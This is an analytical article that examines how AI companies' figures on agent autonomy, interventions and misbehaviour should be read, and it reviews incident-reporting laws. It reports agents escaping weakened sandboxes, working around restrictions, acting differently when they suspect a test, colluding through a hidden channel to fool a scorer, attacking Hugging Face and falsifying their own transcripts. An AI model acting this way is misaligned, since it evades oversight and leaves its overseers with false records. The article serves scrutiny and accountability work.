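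A longer turn doesn't always mean the agent is more independent, because turns also get shorter when a model works faster and longer when it hangs. In Anthropic's sample, 17% of users' interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

The figure also depends on who is using the product, much as Tesla's depends on the mix of roads. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two in every 1,000 turns by established users last more than 45 minutes and no turns by new users do. Once new users account for half of all turns, the 99.9th percentile falls to 45 minutes, although no user has changed how they work.

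Anthropic compares its 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had found that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, could complete about half of the tasks that take a human nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. But the five hours are a human's working time, while the 42 minutes are the agent's. An agent that did five hours' worth of human work in 42 minutes would produce both numbers even if it had no unused capacity. Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable, and its conclusion would be easier to defend without the comparison.

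### What counts as an intervention

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may need 39% less help, but interventions are counted per session, and sessions can change length. If the average session had shrunk from ten turns to six, people would have intervened about 0.55 times per turn in both months.

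In the customer data, experienced users intervene less than new users if approving an action counts as an intervention, but more if only interrupting the agent does. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users switched on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but the data can't show how closely anyone was watching between interruptions.

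Most interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). They also interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. California's count of disengagements had the same weakness as a measure of safety.

Google's figure on human involvement is broader still. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that humans remain involved even as some components become automated.

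A human "contributes" to a change by writing most of it, and arguably also by typing one sentence halfway through. Reviewing the finished code probably doesn't count. Google had said earlier that AI generated 75% of its new code and that human developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. If review counted, the share of changes that needed a human should be close to 100%. The 75% and the 88% can both be true, because the first measures who wrote the code and the second measures who had a hand in the change, and AI could write every line of a change that a human steered.

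The 88% says very little about speed. Suppose that all changes used to take the same amount of human time, and that this time is the only thing limiting progress. If the 12% of changes without a human now take none of it and the rest take as long as before, coding goes

1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14

times as fast. If steering an agent takes a tenth of the time that writing the code took, coding goes

1 ÷ (0.88 × 0.1) ≈ 11

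times as fast. Both are consistent with the published figure.

An AI company that wants to reassure people about runaway progress looks better when it reports many interventions, whereas a carmaker looks better when it reports few. In an interview published in November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the October finding, though both could be defensible because some weeks had passed and "major factor" isn't a quantity. An outside estimate of the same thing would be more useful than either.

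METR made such an estimate for Anthropic in November 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration. Unlike Google's 88%, the estimate has a stated baseline and a range. Anthropic redacted part of METR's report.

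### Per action or per task

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

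One irreversible action in 125 is few per action and could be many per task. If an agent makes 100 tool calls to finish a task, and each has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

The true share of tasks that include an irreversible action is probably lower, because these actions must be concentrated in certain kinds of task. An agent that sends emails takes many of them, while one that edits code on a test server may take none. Anthropic can't calculate the figure per task because it can't reliably tell which of a customer's requests belong to the same task.

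The classification has a weakness that Tesla's sensor triggers don't, because Claude itself judged how risky each call was, how independent the agent was and whether a human was involved. Anthropic checked these labels against internal data where it could, but privacy limits kept its staff from inspecting customers' data by hand. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were tests.

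People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If customers move to harder work, the overall figure of 73% will fall even if people supervise each kind of task as much as before.

Google DeepMind (2026) analysed a million tasks by coding agents to improve its monitoring. Most of the events its system flagged came from an agent misreading an instruction or being overeager, not from adversarial intent. The cause matters to engineers who have to fix the problem, but an overeager agent can still harm users, for example by deleting their files. To calculate how often such events occur, a reader needs the number of flagged events, not the share with each cause.

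### Misbehaviour in a weakened sandbox

Companies also publish how often a model misbehaves in tests. Anthropic tests its models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, that it has deliberately weakened to see whether they use credentials or files from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, a sibling model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

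Mythos 5.2's rate is almost 13 times lower than Mythos 5's and about the same as Opus 5.5's. The improvement over Mythos 5 is real, and large enough to detect with a few dozen scenarios for each model, but its size owes as much to Mythos 5's poor result as to Mythos 5.2's good one. Anthropic would need roughly 120,000 scenarios for each model to detect a true difference between 3.1% and 3.3%.

Neither percentage is a rate of misbehaviour in use. A simple model of what happens in use is

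misbehaviour per task = chance that a task offers the opportunity × chance that the model takes it

The sandbox test estimates only how often an opening leads to an incident. If one real task in 1,000 offered a similar opening, a 3.1% rate would mean 31 incidents per million tasks. If one in 100,000 did, it would mean about 0.3 per million. Customers' safeguards may also be stronger or weaker than the ones Anthropic weakened.

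The choice of test scenarios also affects the figures. ExploitGym is a benchmark that asks agents to break into software through one specified flaw, and its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. The same model would presumably cheat much less on a benchmark without them.

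### Models that suspect a test

Even the second factor, the chance that a model takes an opportunity, may differ between a test and real use. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had a similar result with a pre-release version. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

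A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and behaves perfectly in all of them. For its overall rate of misbehaviour to be 3.1%, its rate in the remaining 4% of scenarios would have to be

0.031 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 78%

The two percentages come from different tests, and nobody has shown that any model behaves so differently when it thinks nobody is checking. The true rate when a model doesn't suspect it is being checked could equally be 3.1% or lower, and the published figure is compatible with all of these rates.

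A model that mentions it might be in a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, and it may behave the same either way. Companies could publish separate rates for runs in which the model mentioned a possible test and runs in which it didn't. The comparison would be imperfect, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

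Suspecting a test may make a model look better than it is, but it can also lead to worse behaviour. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

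### Incidents without a denominator

Anthropic's disclosures between July and October are unusually detailed and are good evidence that certain failures can happen. In one of the four break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. On 9 October, Anthropic also reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

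The reports give cases but no usable rate. Four break-ins in 10,000 test runs would be one in 2,500, while four in ten million would be one in 2.5 million. By the Poisson calculation used for crashes, a count of four is compatible with a long-run average of between about one and ten over the same number of runs. Anthropic presumably knows how many runs it made. It also has data on the use of its products. Its later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Anthropic could publish totals for test runs and product use alongside its incidents, as Waymo publishes its miles.

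A count of incidents also includes only what somebody noticed. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. The federal order requires carmakers to report a serious crash within five days of learning of it.

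Delays like this distort trends. If a company had three incidents every month and took two months to find each one, its list would always show none for the latest two months, as if the incidents had just stopped.

Detection may also be getting harder. Companies often use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's December findings, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a monitor that used to catch 80% of misbehaviour catches only 40%, the number of detected incidents halves even though the agents behave as before. Tesla's count also misses crashes that destroy the transmitter, but a new version of the car doesn't make its crashes harder to detect.

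### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest outside check on an AI company's account of its agents followed an attack in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

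OpenAI had meant to isolate its tens of thousands of agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Many had already worked out how to produce the right answer but believed the scorer would check how they got it. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check.

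The rate of misbehaviour depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that used the message board and at most about 3.5% of all those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. An incident report could also count the attack as one event. The agents recruited one another, so the 700 attackers can't be treated like 700 independent car crashes, and neither percentage would predict much about a test in which agents couldn't communicate.

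The agents also interfered with the evidence. They researched ways to falsify, edit or delete the transcripts of their own work, and found how to make a record show a different command from the one they had run. Over 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained such false entries, all of them small, obvious experiments. METR saw no sign that anyone had successfully altered the records on a larger scale but couldn't rule it out, partly because agents had gained administrator access to a relevant computer system before OpenAI copied the message board.

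METR had more access than Tesla has given any outsider in the United States. Its investigators spent six days on site over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and read transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample can show how the attackers behaved, but it's a poor guide to how many agents didn't take part. After METR pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and concluded that it had transcripts of the agents behind well over 95% of the activity.

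The terms still favoured OpenAI. The company limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR did not examine OpenAI's planned remedies or check the claims in the company's own report. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement, and it did remove some context on how the main model involved had been trained and used. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had over 100. METR states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where its report says otherwise.

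METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some decisions during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

Crash investigators rarely have too much data to analyze themselves, but the transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack also used. METR found that the agents doing the analysis made errors, in one case missing a large amount of data, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. It couldn't rule out that they had sometimes lied.

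The report nonetheless disclosed much that OpenAI had no duty to publish. For example, several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Fortune's same-day coverage, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot".

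METR thinks outsiders conducting later investigations should also establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That could take weeks or months. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked for access like the NTSB's, with full editorial independence, and for a law to compel it after sufficiently serious incidents.

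The Dutch vehicle authority could refuse Tesla approval if the company withheld data, but it published almost nothing of what it found. METR, by contrast, published findings on 1,200 agents but had no power over OpenAI.

### When governments do the testing

Government testers can run their own experiments on a model before release, so they don't have to rely on the company's choice of scenarios. AISI's 96% came from such an experiment. But models may detect that they are being tested in these experiments too.

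AISI has also reported an incident of its own. In August 2026 it said that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken "sustained action against real people" beyond their task. It had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk evaluations and by 1 October had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. The institute then resumed most of its work.

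These changes are sensible, but they may make tests a worse guide to how an agent behaves in use, because a restricted connection and simulated websites give it more clues that it is being tested. Carmakers don't face quite the same trade-off, because a car doesn't drive more carefully when it is on a test track.

### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now provide for reports of serious AI incidents. All three apply only to developers of the most advanced models.

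| Law | What must be reported | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Injury or death after a model is stolen or escapes control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, with effect from January 2027 | Largely the same kinds of incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
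| The EU's AI Act, whose duties for these developers began in August 2025 | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |

The thresholds are far higher than the one for cars, where a robotaxi crash must be reported if someone claims an injury, even without proof. The false police tip would not qualify under California's law because it hurt nobody. Most of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed probably would not qualify either.

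It is harder to say whether California's law covers the attack on Hugging Face. The law applies when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It might apply here because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, and the agents studied how to falsify their records. But OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that an attack over a benchmark score showed no greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from one incident.

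California's law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are made in good faith. NHTSA's crash-reporting order has no such rule for carmakers. But California's ban would not cover a misleading figure about everyday errors, and most published figures about agents concern everyday behaviour.

The public will see little of the resulting data. California exempts the incident reports from its public-records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Nobody will be able to match an entry to a company's own disclosure, as Lambert matched Tesla's crashes to local news stories. None of the three laws requires a company to report how much people use its agents, so even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to calculate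 an incident rate.
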